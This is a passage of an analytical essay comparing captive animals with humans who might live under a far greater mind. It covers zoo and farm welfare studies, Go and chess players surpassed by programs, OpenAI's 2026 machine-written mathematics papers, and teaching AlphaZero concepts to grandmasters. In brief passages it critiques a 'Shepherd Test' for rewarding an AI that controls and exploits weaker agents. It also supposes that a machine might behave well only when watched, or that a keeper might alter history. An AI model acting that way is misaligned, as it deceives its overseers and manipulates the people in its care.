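Animals can live longer in captivity yet be less healthy. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found that male king penguins lived to a median age of 20.7 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. They also estimated the birds' biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. Zoo penguins appeared 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild ones of the same age, perhaps because they ate regularly and no longer swam hundreds of kilometres for food. The birds in the DNA study were all still alive, so nobody knows yet whether the difference will shorten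 their lives. These findings are also consistent with zoos keeping alive frail birds that would have died at sea.

So if a greater mind doubled the human lifespan, that would be good evidence of its skill as a doctor but much weaker evidence that people were living well under its care.

### An open door and a harder meal

In *Enclosure choice and well being in giant pandas*, Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005) tested whether choice itself makes captivity better. They observed four pandas when the animals had to stay in their exhibit and when they could also go into a bedroom behind it. With the door open, the pandas were no more active, but they showed fewer signs of agitation and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. This fits the idea that having a choice calmed them. But there were only four pandas, and the open door also gave them more room and somewhere to get away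 from visitors.

*Updating the Five Provisions*, a recent article on welfare standards, says that an animal has a real choice only if its options lead to different outcomes. By that standard, people would have no real choice if a greater mind let them vote on everything but always did what it had already planned. The article adds that a sense of control can affect how an animal feels even when the animal doesn't use that control.

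Giving an animal choices also helps when its keeper doesn't know what it needs. *Influence of enclosure design on the behaviour and welfare of Pogona vitticeps*, a study of bearded dragons, makes this case for pet reptiles, whose needs scientists understand poorly. A greater mind that had never felt hunger or loneliness might have the same reason to let people choose for themselves.

Some animals will also work for food they could get without effort, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Rats have pressed levers for pellets with a full dish beside them. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* reports that captive maned wolves found half their diet by searching through vegetation, even though the same food was available on a tray. These results suggest that some creatures value working for what they need, and would lose something if someone else provided everything.

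Later experiments have found many exceptions. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, divided the meals of 38 dogs between an open tray and a mat with food hidden among strips of fleece. Many dogs searched the mat while there was still food in the tray, but as a group they didn't prefer to start with the mat. Fatter dogs went to the mat first more often. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, tested 17 pet cats, and none of them preferred to work for food. The kea, a very playful parrot, will open a container to get better food, but according to *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, it chooses at random when the free food is just as good.

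One explanation is that animals work to learn where else they might find food. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* mentions that Mongolian gerbils prefer hard-to-reach food only when they can't see it. If this explanation is right, the urge to work might weaken in a world where a reliable provider had removed all uncertainty. When free food is available, domestic chickens do work for food less than the wild jungle fowl they descend from.

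The comparison with human redundancy is limited. A rat that presses a lever gets a pellet and does not know that the experimenter could have delivered it more efficiently. The experiments can suggest that effort is sometimes enjoyable, but not that people would still find it worthwhile if they knew nobody needed their effort.

### Dogs that look back

Living with people may also make animals less willing to solve problems alone. In 2003, the ethologist Ádám Miklósi and his colleagues trained dogs and hand-raised wolves to get meat by opening a bin or pulling a rope, and then secretly made the task impossible. The wolves mostly kept trying, while the dogs soon turned to look at the person behind them. Because people had raised the wolves too, Miklósi's team attributed the difference to domestication, and thought that a readiness to look at human faces had helped dogs learn to communicate with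 us.

Looking back at a person might be an intelligent request for help or a way of giving up. In 2015, the American researcher Monique Udell gave dogs and wolves a container that they could open if they kept trying. Eight of ten wolves opened it within two minutes, compared with one of twenty adult dogs. Some of the dogs did better when their owners encouraged them, so caution, and not only lack of skill, seems to have held them back. Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues reported in 2017 that the animals that gave up soonest also looked at people most, which makes looking back weaker evidence of a special gift for communication.

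Asking a person for help is often sensible for a dog, because people can open almost anything, but it works only while there is somebody to ask. People who lived with a far more capable helper might develop the same habit, even without selective breeding. They might then lose the persistence they would need if the helper left or they wanted to manage without it.

Some kinds of dependence can fade. *Release From Captivity Allows African Savannah Elephant Movement Patterns to Converge* found that elephants from a reserve that had once offered tourists rides came to move like wild elephants after their release. Other effects of captivity may last longer. *Investigating the adaptive coping mechanisms of rewilded elephants* reports higher stress hormone levels in released adults that had spent 15 years or more in captivity than in adults that had always been wild. This difference could reflect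 captivity, the need to start a new life, or both.

### Whether a contented captive can complain

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argued in 2009 that keeping an animal in a zoo usually does not wrong it if it is healthy, calm and long-lived. On his view, freedom is good for most animals only because it helps them to avoid suffering and get what they enjoy. Humans have an additional interest in freedom because, unlike most animals, they can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of how to live. Someone who ran a person's life for her would therefore wrong her even if she was comfortable.

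The pandas do not refute Cochrane, because he can say that the open door helped them only by making them calmer. His argument also does not support a greater mind keeping humans as we keep dogs, since people have the interest that he says dogs lack. This holds even if human plans for life looked as simple to that mind as a dog's wishes look to us, because his argument depends on whether a being can make such plans, not on how sophisticated they are.

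The philosopher Lori Gruen thinks that captivity can wrong an animal even if the animal feels fine. She writes that people violate animals' "wild dignity" by making them perform for amusement or stopping them from controlling their own lives. A chimpanzee in a dress may enjoy the attention, but the people laughing at it are still treating it as a toy. Critics may doubt that this wrongs an animal that has no idea why anyone is laughing. There would be much less reason for doubt if a greater mind put people on display, because the people would understand what was happening.

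In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that people made domesticated animals part of human society by breeding them to depend on it, and therefore owe them membership of that society. They think dogs and cows should be citizens, with a right to live in that society, to receive care and to have their interests count when people make the rules. Since animals cannot vote, people who know them well should work out what they want from how they behave. Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that dependence is undignified, because every human depends on others too.

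They compare wild animals instead to sovereign peoples with a right to their own territory. People who had just encountered a greater mind would be more like wild animals, and could ask it to leave them and their land alone. After several centuries in its care, their descendants might be unable to feed themselves. Leaving them alone would then be cruel, and they would have a better claim to share in making the rules. On this view, a greater mind would owe people more if it had made them dependent. But Pettit would want them to have real control over the rules, not just a keeper who considered their wishes.

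### Farms, and animals in the way

Zoo animals and pets are a small minority of the animals under human control. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them chickens, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. People have also changed farm animals through breeding. In 2014, Canadian researchers raised a type of chicken from 1957 and one from 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older type weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer type about 4.2 kilograms. Birds that grow this fast often have trouble walking.

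Many farmers care about their animals, and farming is not generally a result of hatred, but the care usually stops where it would cost more than customers will pay. Intelligence doesn't explain which animals people protect. Pigs do about as well as dogs on many tests of learning, yet people care for dogs as pets and eat pigs. What people want from each animal matters more. If greater minds treated us as we treat animals, our fate might likewise depend less on how clever we were than on whether they wanted us for company, for work or for a use that harmed us.

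Greater minds might also want nothing from us, as people want nothing from most wild animals. In 2018, the biologist Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues estimated that the world's livestock weighed about fourteen times as much as its wild mammals. Hunters killed many of the wild mammals that had disappeared, but others died out because people wanted their land for fields and towns. Stephen Hawking described this kind of indifference when he compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric dam whose builders have nothing against ants.

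Indifference does little harm when the stronger party needs nothing the weaker one has. For most of history, for example, humans hardly affected fish in the deepest parts of the ocean. But an indifferent party doesn't help either. People rarely treat wild animals for parasites or feed them through a hard winter, and a greater mind that respected our independence in the same way might leave us with diseases it could easily cure.

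### The Shepherd Test

The mixture of care and use in our treatment of animals has inspired a proposal for judging machines. In June 2025, three researchers at IBM proposed a "Shepherd Test", which would examine how a superintelligent system treated weaker agents. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, chose the name because a shepherd protects the flock but sometimes kills members of it. They list four things to look for:

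- The system cares for weaker agents, for example by teaching or protecting them.
- It influences or controls them for its own purposes.
- It may use them for its own ends, even at the cost of their freedom or existence.
- It can give a moral justification for what it does.

For example, they imagine a household robot that is rewarded only for running the house well and shares the home with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a simulated pet. Researchers could watch whether it freed the cleaning robot when it got stuck, or kept the pet from its charger to save energy, and then ask the household robot why.

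Watching how a powerful system treats weaker ones is sensible because it could provide evidence before people were the weaker party. But this test would reward the wrong behaviour. To pass, a system must score far above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for using weaker agents, controlling them and putting its own survival first, but it need only reach a "bounded" threshold for care. A machine that helped weaker agents and never exploited them would fail, while one that treated them much as a well-managed farm treats its animals could pass. The scoring rule also leaves out moral justification, which the researchers call crucial.

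Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that a machine that passed their test would recognise the dangers of domesticating humans and avoid them, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that demands so much use and control. The test makes more sense as a warning that a machine has begun to treat others as we treat animals, in which case nobody should want a machine to pass.

Even in a better version, a machine's kindness to a toy robot would be poor evidence of how it would treat humans, since people who are kind to dogs may be cruel to pigs. A clever enough machine might also behave well only because it knew someone was watching.

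### A captive that can talk

Humans differ from captive animals in ways that would make life under a greater mind better in some respects and worse in others. Speech would mostly help, by preventing many of the mistakes that well-meaning keepers make with animals. Scientists had to test the pandas' urine to find out whether an open door did them good, but a person can ask for the door to be opened and explain why.

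People can also object to being kept at all. An objection could persuade a greater mind that cared about reasons or needed people to cooperate. A mind that did neither might respond to protests only by guarding people more closely. Ignoring their objections would also be more clearly wrong than keeping a panda, because people would have told the mind that they refused and why.

Being able to plan would usually make confinement worse for people than for animals. A hen that cannot reach a dust bath misses something she wants now, whereas a person might lose a career, a marriage or a journey she had been looking forward to for ten years. Planning can also make confinement easier to bear, as when prisoners write books or earn degrees in their cells, but only if the keeper allows them something to plan for.

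An animal born in a zoo presumably doesn't know that anyone is keeping it there. People kept by a far greater mind would know, and a comfortable room feels different once you know the door is locked. But knowing would also let them consent, which an animal can't do. Patients agree to quarantine and monks agree to live under an abbot, and few people think of either as captives. Consent wouldn't mean much, though, unless people could both refuse and change their minds later.

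Humans could also compare their lives with other lives. They might envy ancestors who had governed themselves, and many would feel the humiliation that Kant described even if they lacked nothing. The comparison might also console them if those ancestors had lost half their children to disease. For people born under a greater mind, the effect would depend largely on whether they could learn the truth about how others had lived, so a keeper that wanted contented humans would have a motive to alter the historical record.

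A greater mind would also differ from a human keeper. People and dogs are both mammals, and a whimper moves us partly because we make similar sounds when we are hurt. A machine or a visitor from another planet might lack this natural sympathy, which would leave us worse off than dogs. But it might understand its captives far better than zoos understand theirs. Twenty years passed between the discovery that wide-ranging carnivores pace and the evidence that a nomadic life was the more important factor, and a much better scientist might have found this far sooner. Such understanding would help people only if the mind wanted them to live well. Farmers have long known that hens like to scratch, perch and bathe in dust, but most hens still live where they can do little of this because it makes eggs cheaper.

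## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics when machines pulled ahead?

Unlike captive animals, chess players, Go professionals and mathematicians can tell us how it feels to live with minds greater than their own. Programs overtook the best chess players in the early 2000s and the best Go players in 2016. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written papers, some with claimed solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Each case is a natural experiment in being surpassed, but only within a single field.

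### Better moves after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In the second game it made a move that it calculated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Players learn from childhood to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth.

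*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, to judge 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. If the best move gave a player a 54 per cent chance of winning and the move he chose gave him 51 per cent, his move scored 97 out of 100. Scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. The comparison allows for differences between players, so the rise is not merely due to stronger players entering the records.

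Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from all earlier games in the records. They took the number of the first move at which the sequence of moves matched no earlier game and subtracted it from 60, so a game that departed at move 10 scored 50, and one that departed at move 25 scored 35. These scores tend to fall as the records grow, because there are more old games to repeat, but they rose sharply after 2016.

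The table compares the quality of moves with that of an ordinary move before 2016, for the same player at the same stage of a game. Changes are in percentage points of winning chance.

| | Moves that broke new ground | All other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | −0.61 | 0 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.50 | +0.60 |

Shin and colleagues found that novel moves were still slightly worse than other moves, but the gap had shrunk from about 0.6 points to about 0.1. They leave open whether novelty caused the general improvement.

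Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had become unlike any earlier game, so nobody could have memorised the right replies. Play still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also gave better replies just after an opponent had departed from the programs' preferred line.
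- The jump in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had come before AlphaGo.

So the professionals had learned something more general than a list of answers. One weakness is that the program used to score their play was much like those they trained with, and would give higher scores to anyone who had picked up its style. But that style wins games, so this matters less than it would in judging poems.

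It is harder to be sure that the programs caused the improvement, because nearly every professional gained access to them at about the same time. The closest thing to a control group is South Korean Go players who could not use the new programs during their military service. An earlier study, cited in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), found that these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The timing also suggests that studying the programs mattered more than the shock of Lee's defeat. The same paper cites research in which the quality of play stayed about the same until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise concludes that people seem to make better decisions after observing an AI's reasoning.

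### Slower progress in chess

Machines overtook chess players more gradually. An IBM computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the programs that players could run at home did not match the highest human ratings until about 2006. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the best players under 20 and over 65. The top players improved fairly steadily. The juniors improved suddenly in about 1999, when home computers and the internet gave them strong opponents and huge collections of games, and the players over 65 did so in the mid-2010s.

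The neural-network chess programs of the late 2010s, close relatives of AlphaGo, produced no such leap among top chess players. The players' accuracy even slipped in 2020 and 2021. Chess probably differed from Go because its players had already trained with superhuman programs for a decade, so they had less to learn from the new ones.

Bilalić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the top players' accuracy and the strength of the best program available each year. This is weak evidence that the programs made players more accurate, because any two things that rise over 36 years will tend to correlate. They mention a better comparison from the 1980s, when West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. Children have also earned the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, at ever younger ages. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years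 and 6 months stood from 1958 to 1991, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

Most champions did not stop trying after machines passed them in chess and Go. People kept getting better at both games, and the machines probably helped.

### Fewer ways to begin

The improvement has made professionals play more alike. Go players learn standard patterns for the corners of the board, which leave both sides about equally well placed. Choi, Kang and colleagues (*The dual edges of AI*, 2025) studied these patterns, which they defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of those played before 2017, and their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent. One pattern went from almost nothing to 18.7 per cent.

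Another of their measures, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. It would have risen by the same amount if players had gone from using 200 equally common patterns to using 20.

The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that a program shows which pattern is better without explaining why, and that only very strong players can work out how to follow it up. The strongest players may also have the most to lose from a slightly worse opening. The study has no comparison group, but Choi and colleagues point out that the figures had been stable for about 15 years before the programs arrived.

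The change looks smaller in a much longer record. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He measured variety by an "effective number" of openings, which gives little weight to rare ones. Variety fell to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. In 2018 the mix of openings changed unusually fast, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1920s and 1930s abandoned openings that had lasted for centuries and tried dozens of strange new ones.

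Beheim found that openings were most varied when players formed many small communities, and less varied once travel and the internet joined them into a few large ones. This may explain why variety was already low in 2012. Many other things changed over those four centuries, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

These findings seem to conflict with the jump in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, but the studies measure different things. Choi and colleagues looked at one corner at a time, Beheim at two moves, and Shin and colleagues at the whole board over many moves. If most players switch to the same new corner pattern, corners become more alike, but each game soon reaches new whole-board positions because few earlier games used that pattern. If this explanation is right, novelty should decline again as more games are played with the new pattern.

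The first moves also offer some comfort to anyone who fears that a greater mind would show human effort to have been worthless, because people had evidently found many of the good ones already, though not all. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing against itself. Beheim points out that superhuman programs trained this way settled on many of the openings that people already preferred. Silver says AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had developed over thousands of years, and later dropped some of them for its own.

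### A rise that started too early

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that professionals have also learned from machines to leave more of the board unsettled. They measure what they call tension by treating the board as a network, in which each point is a connected group of stones or an area that both sides are still fighting over. Two points are strongly linked if placing one more stone at random tends to change the prospects of both, and links between nearby points are given more weight. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many points are strongly linked at once.

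Suppose a board has four groups. If they form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. If all four groups are linked to one another with strength 1, the tension is 3. In the second case, a player cannot settle one fight without affecting all the others.

Cerioli and colleagues calculated tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension rose over time, and a linear trend accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643). A trend this strong would be unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.002).

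But a straight line does not describe the change very well. Tension stayed level until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. AlphaGo cannot have caused a rise that began eight years before its victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with an earlier generation of programs, such as Crazy Stone. Those programs are a doubtful explanation, because in 2008 even the best of them needed a head start of seven or more stones to beat professionals, who had little to learn from them. Online play and large collections of games seem more likely causes, though AlphaGo may still have accelerated the change.

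Greater skill does not explain the rise in tension either. Among amateurs, tension falls steadily with skill, because beginners crowd their stones together in messy local fights. Professionals, however, have become both more skilful and more willing to leave fights unresolved, which also leads them into errors. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points, and looked only at positions that either side could still win. Professionals made errors on 4.4 per cent of their moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for a mixed group of tournament programs. Near the end of the game, the professionals' rate approached 15 per cent. People can copy some of a superior player's habits without the memory and stamina that make those habits safe.

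### Why Lee Sedol retired

Records of moves cannot show whether players still enjoy the game. Shin and colleagues quote Lee Sedol as saying, just after his match with AlphaGo, that it had made him question human creativity and realise "that I must study Go more". He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated".

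In interviews in 2024, Lee Sedol said that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his whole world and that he could no longer enjoy Go. He had learned it as an art that two players create together, and now it felt more like checking moves against an answer sheet. AI may not have been his only reason for leaving professional Go, since he had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professionals' association. He has since designed board games and taught at a university.

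Lee complained that he could no longer be the best and that the game had lost its mystery once a machine could give the answer. A greater mind that stayed out of competitions but answered every question would cause only the second loss.

The Norwegian chess champion Magnus Carlsen reacted very differently. In 2019 he called AlphaZero, a program from the makers of AlphaGo that plays chess as well as Go, his hero. He said it had made him a very different player and that "it's been a great ride", according to Bilalić and colleagues. Age may explain much of the contrast. Home computers could outplay any human by the time Carlsen was about 16, five years before he became the world's highest-rated player, so he never had a place above the machines to lose. Lee had been a champion for over a decade when AlphaGo beat him. If this is the reason, people born after a greater mind arrives might be much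 less troubled by it than those who remember life without it.

Players who grew up with superior machines can still find them frustrating. Carlsen, for example, has promoted Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game. This makes the opening difficult again, because players can't rely on moves they have prepared with a computer.

The South Korean novelist Jang Kang-myung interviewed about thirty current and former Go professionals for a book he published in 2025. He treats them as people who have already been through what other professions, including his own, will face. The game survived and its players improved, but some felt they had lost things they valued, such as a personal style and the authority to say what a good move was. Other players have adapted happily, so neither Lee nor Carlsen represents all professional players.

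Most accounts come from players who stayed or were already famous. If AI led mid-ranked professionals to quit, these accounts will make players seem more contented than the profession as a whole was. This may have happened in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* found that the results of professional players split into two separate clusters in 2018 and 2019, and suggests that the spread of AI led players to retire earlier. But this is an inference from game results, which cannot show whether the players became discouraged or were just losing more often.

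### Players who were never going to be champions

Amateurs have much less to lose. A club player has always known that thousands of people could beat her, and a machine stronger than all of them doesn't change her chances against other club members. She can also learn from free software that finds the mistakes in any game she has played.

Chess has become far more popular since machines surpassed people. The website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, and in 2025 that it had 200 million. Many of these accounts belong to people who seldom play or have more than one. Audiences have grown as well. Between March and August 2020, people watched about 41 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch, about four times as much as in the previous six months. The pandemic had closed most other entertainments, and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought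 in more players that autumn.

The figures show that people don't necessarily lose interest in an activity once a machine does it better, though nobody can say how popular chess would be if computers had never mastered it. Engines regularly play one another at a level no human can reach, but far fewer people watch those games than watch human ones, as we would expect from Agar's account of superhuman feats.

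The evidence for Go is less clear. Beheim writes that more people play it than ever before, but his data cover games between strong players. In Japan, the estimated number of Go players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, as older players died and fewer young people took up the game.

Players can keep machines out of games, an advantage that most work lacks. Tournament officials search players for hidden devices, and websites close the accounts of people who cheat with engines, so a human can still win. Games also have clear winners, so players can see their improvement in their results. Excluding the better player does no harm because nobody needs the result of a chess game for anything else, whereas a hospital could not refuse a better diagnosis to make the contest fairer for its doctors.

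### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is closer to ordinary work than chess or Go, because a proof is useful to other people whoever finds it. It is also where machines have advanced most suddenly. In October 2025, though, an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers that contained solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of a solution.

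A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and to an algebra question open since the 1940s.

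The most famous claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, about the points at which a function called zeta equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point has a real part (its horizontal position on a graph) between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is always exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims that it is never more than 7/8. That is much weaker than the hypothesis, but mathematicians had never been able to rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that this result did not follow the procedure used for most of the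 others in the release, and that people edited the text to make it more readable.

Many but not all of the proofs come with a Lean version that a program can check. An OpenAI representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. It says it found the problems in an internal audit.

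Independent checking had barely begun. OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed the results. If one expert needed a month for each manuscript, checking them all would take 60 years of work. A Lean proof makes checking much easier, but Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians still have to examine the assumptions and judge whether the result matters.

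This is urgent because a false result does harm mainly when other work relies on it. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers, and a single mistake could spread much further if mathematicians begin to build on proofs that no person has read and no program has checked.

### Proofs that experts cannot read

A correct proof may still teach people very little. A mathematician's article in Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who found that the model had attempted one of his favourite problems. He tried to read the paper and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". A mathematician who can't follow a proof learns only that the theorem is true, whereas Go professionals can learn from a program's strange new move, even if nobody explains it, by trying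 it in hundreds of games and seeing what happens.

The theorem may still be useful, since other proofs can rely on it. But mathematicians also work on hard problems because the attempt produces new methods and reveals connections between distant subjects. An unreadable proof settles the question without providing either, and gives others less reason to keep trying. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the results, and that future papers will have better explanations. Some mathematicians might enjoy interpreting the proofs, as scholars enjoy interpreting a difficult ancient text, but others would see it as a poor substitute for discovery.

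Many mathematicians are angry. After OpenAI announced its proof about moving fluids in September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. When the October manuscripts appeared, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the release "a demonstration of power". Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the group's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

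Much of this anger is about how a company behaved. The critics object to publishing hundreds of unreviewed papers at once and to using mathematics as advertising. Two mathematicians who had been working on the fluid problem also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. People could make all these complaints about a careless human rival, so the complaints are poor evidence of how mathematicians would feel about a greater mind that published slowly, explained itself well and gave credit to others.

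Two other comments are more directly about being surpassed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said before the October release that AI had risen within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a leading researcher. He compared it to an approaching tsunami whose size mathematicians could see but whose full effects they had not yet felt. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a man who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest and suddenly finds himself beside a huge resort with a helipad and heated pools. The man's skills are as real as ever, and some people would still go camping, but he learned his skills out of necessity and no longer needs them.

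Mathematicians cannot protect their research by excluding computers, as chess players do with their competitions. They could hold contests without computers, as schoolchildren already do at mathematical olympiads, but research depends on unsolved problems, and once a machine solves one, it is no longer open for people to solve. The losses may also fall unevenly. A professor with a secure post can spend her time understanding the new proofs, while a doctoral student may find that a model has already solved the problem his thesis was about.

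It is too early to know how mathematicians will respond to the machines' advances. Nearly all those quoted in the news are eminent, and they spoke within days or weeks of the announcements. Early reactions can also change. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol first resolved to study harder, and he did not retire until more than three years later.

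## Can people learn from stronger systems and check their claims?

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the new programs played as they did. Researchers have since tried to extract ideas from a superhuman program and teach them to experts. Others have tested whether people can judge a stronger system's answers when they could not have found those answers themselves.

### Extracting an idea from AlphaZero

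In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in layers, and each layer describes the position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, which gives a high total when the concept is present and a low one when it is absent. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for the weights v that

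minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights, sets most of them to zero and so keeps the concept simple. If a concept was something to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

The layers had up to 16,384 numbers, but suppose one had only three, and the second was always above 5 in the preferred line and below 2 in the others. A weight on the second number alone would then be enough to separate the preferred line from the others.

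Many of the concepts this method finds are already familiar to chess players or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

- They searched positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A concept found there was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late.
- They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new ones, to see whether the concept could be taught. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
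- They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

At these rates, about 17 of every thousand candidates would pass the last two tests.

One surviving concept involved provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one position, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it farther along the same diagonal, let a black pawn chase it away, and retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

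### Four champions before and after

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
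|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The fourth player's printed gain of 6 percentage points would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and each changed score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten would rise about one time in eighteen. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But that error is too small given how much the changes varied across concepts, and the usual calculation puts it at 0.3 or more.

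With only four players, the study can show that such learning is possible but not how common it is. It also leaves open what the players learned, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have tested this, and the researchers had used such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of the program. The players may also have gotten some first-round answers wrong because they didn't calculate far enough ahead, rather than because they lacked a concept.

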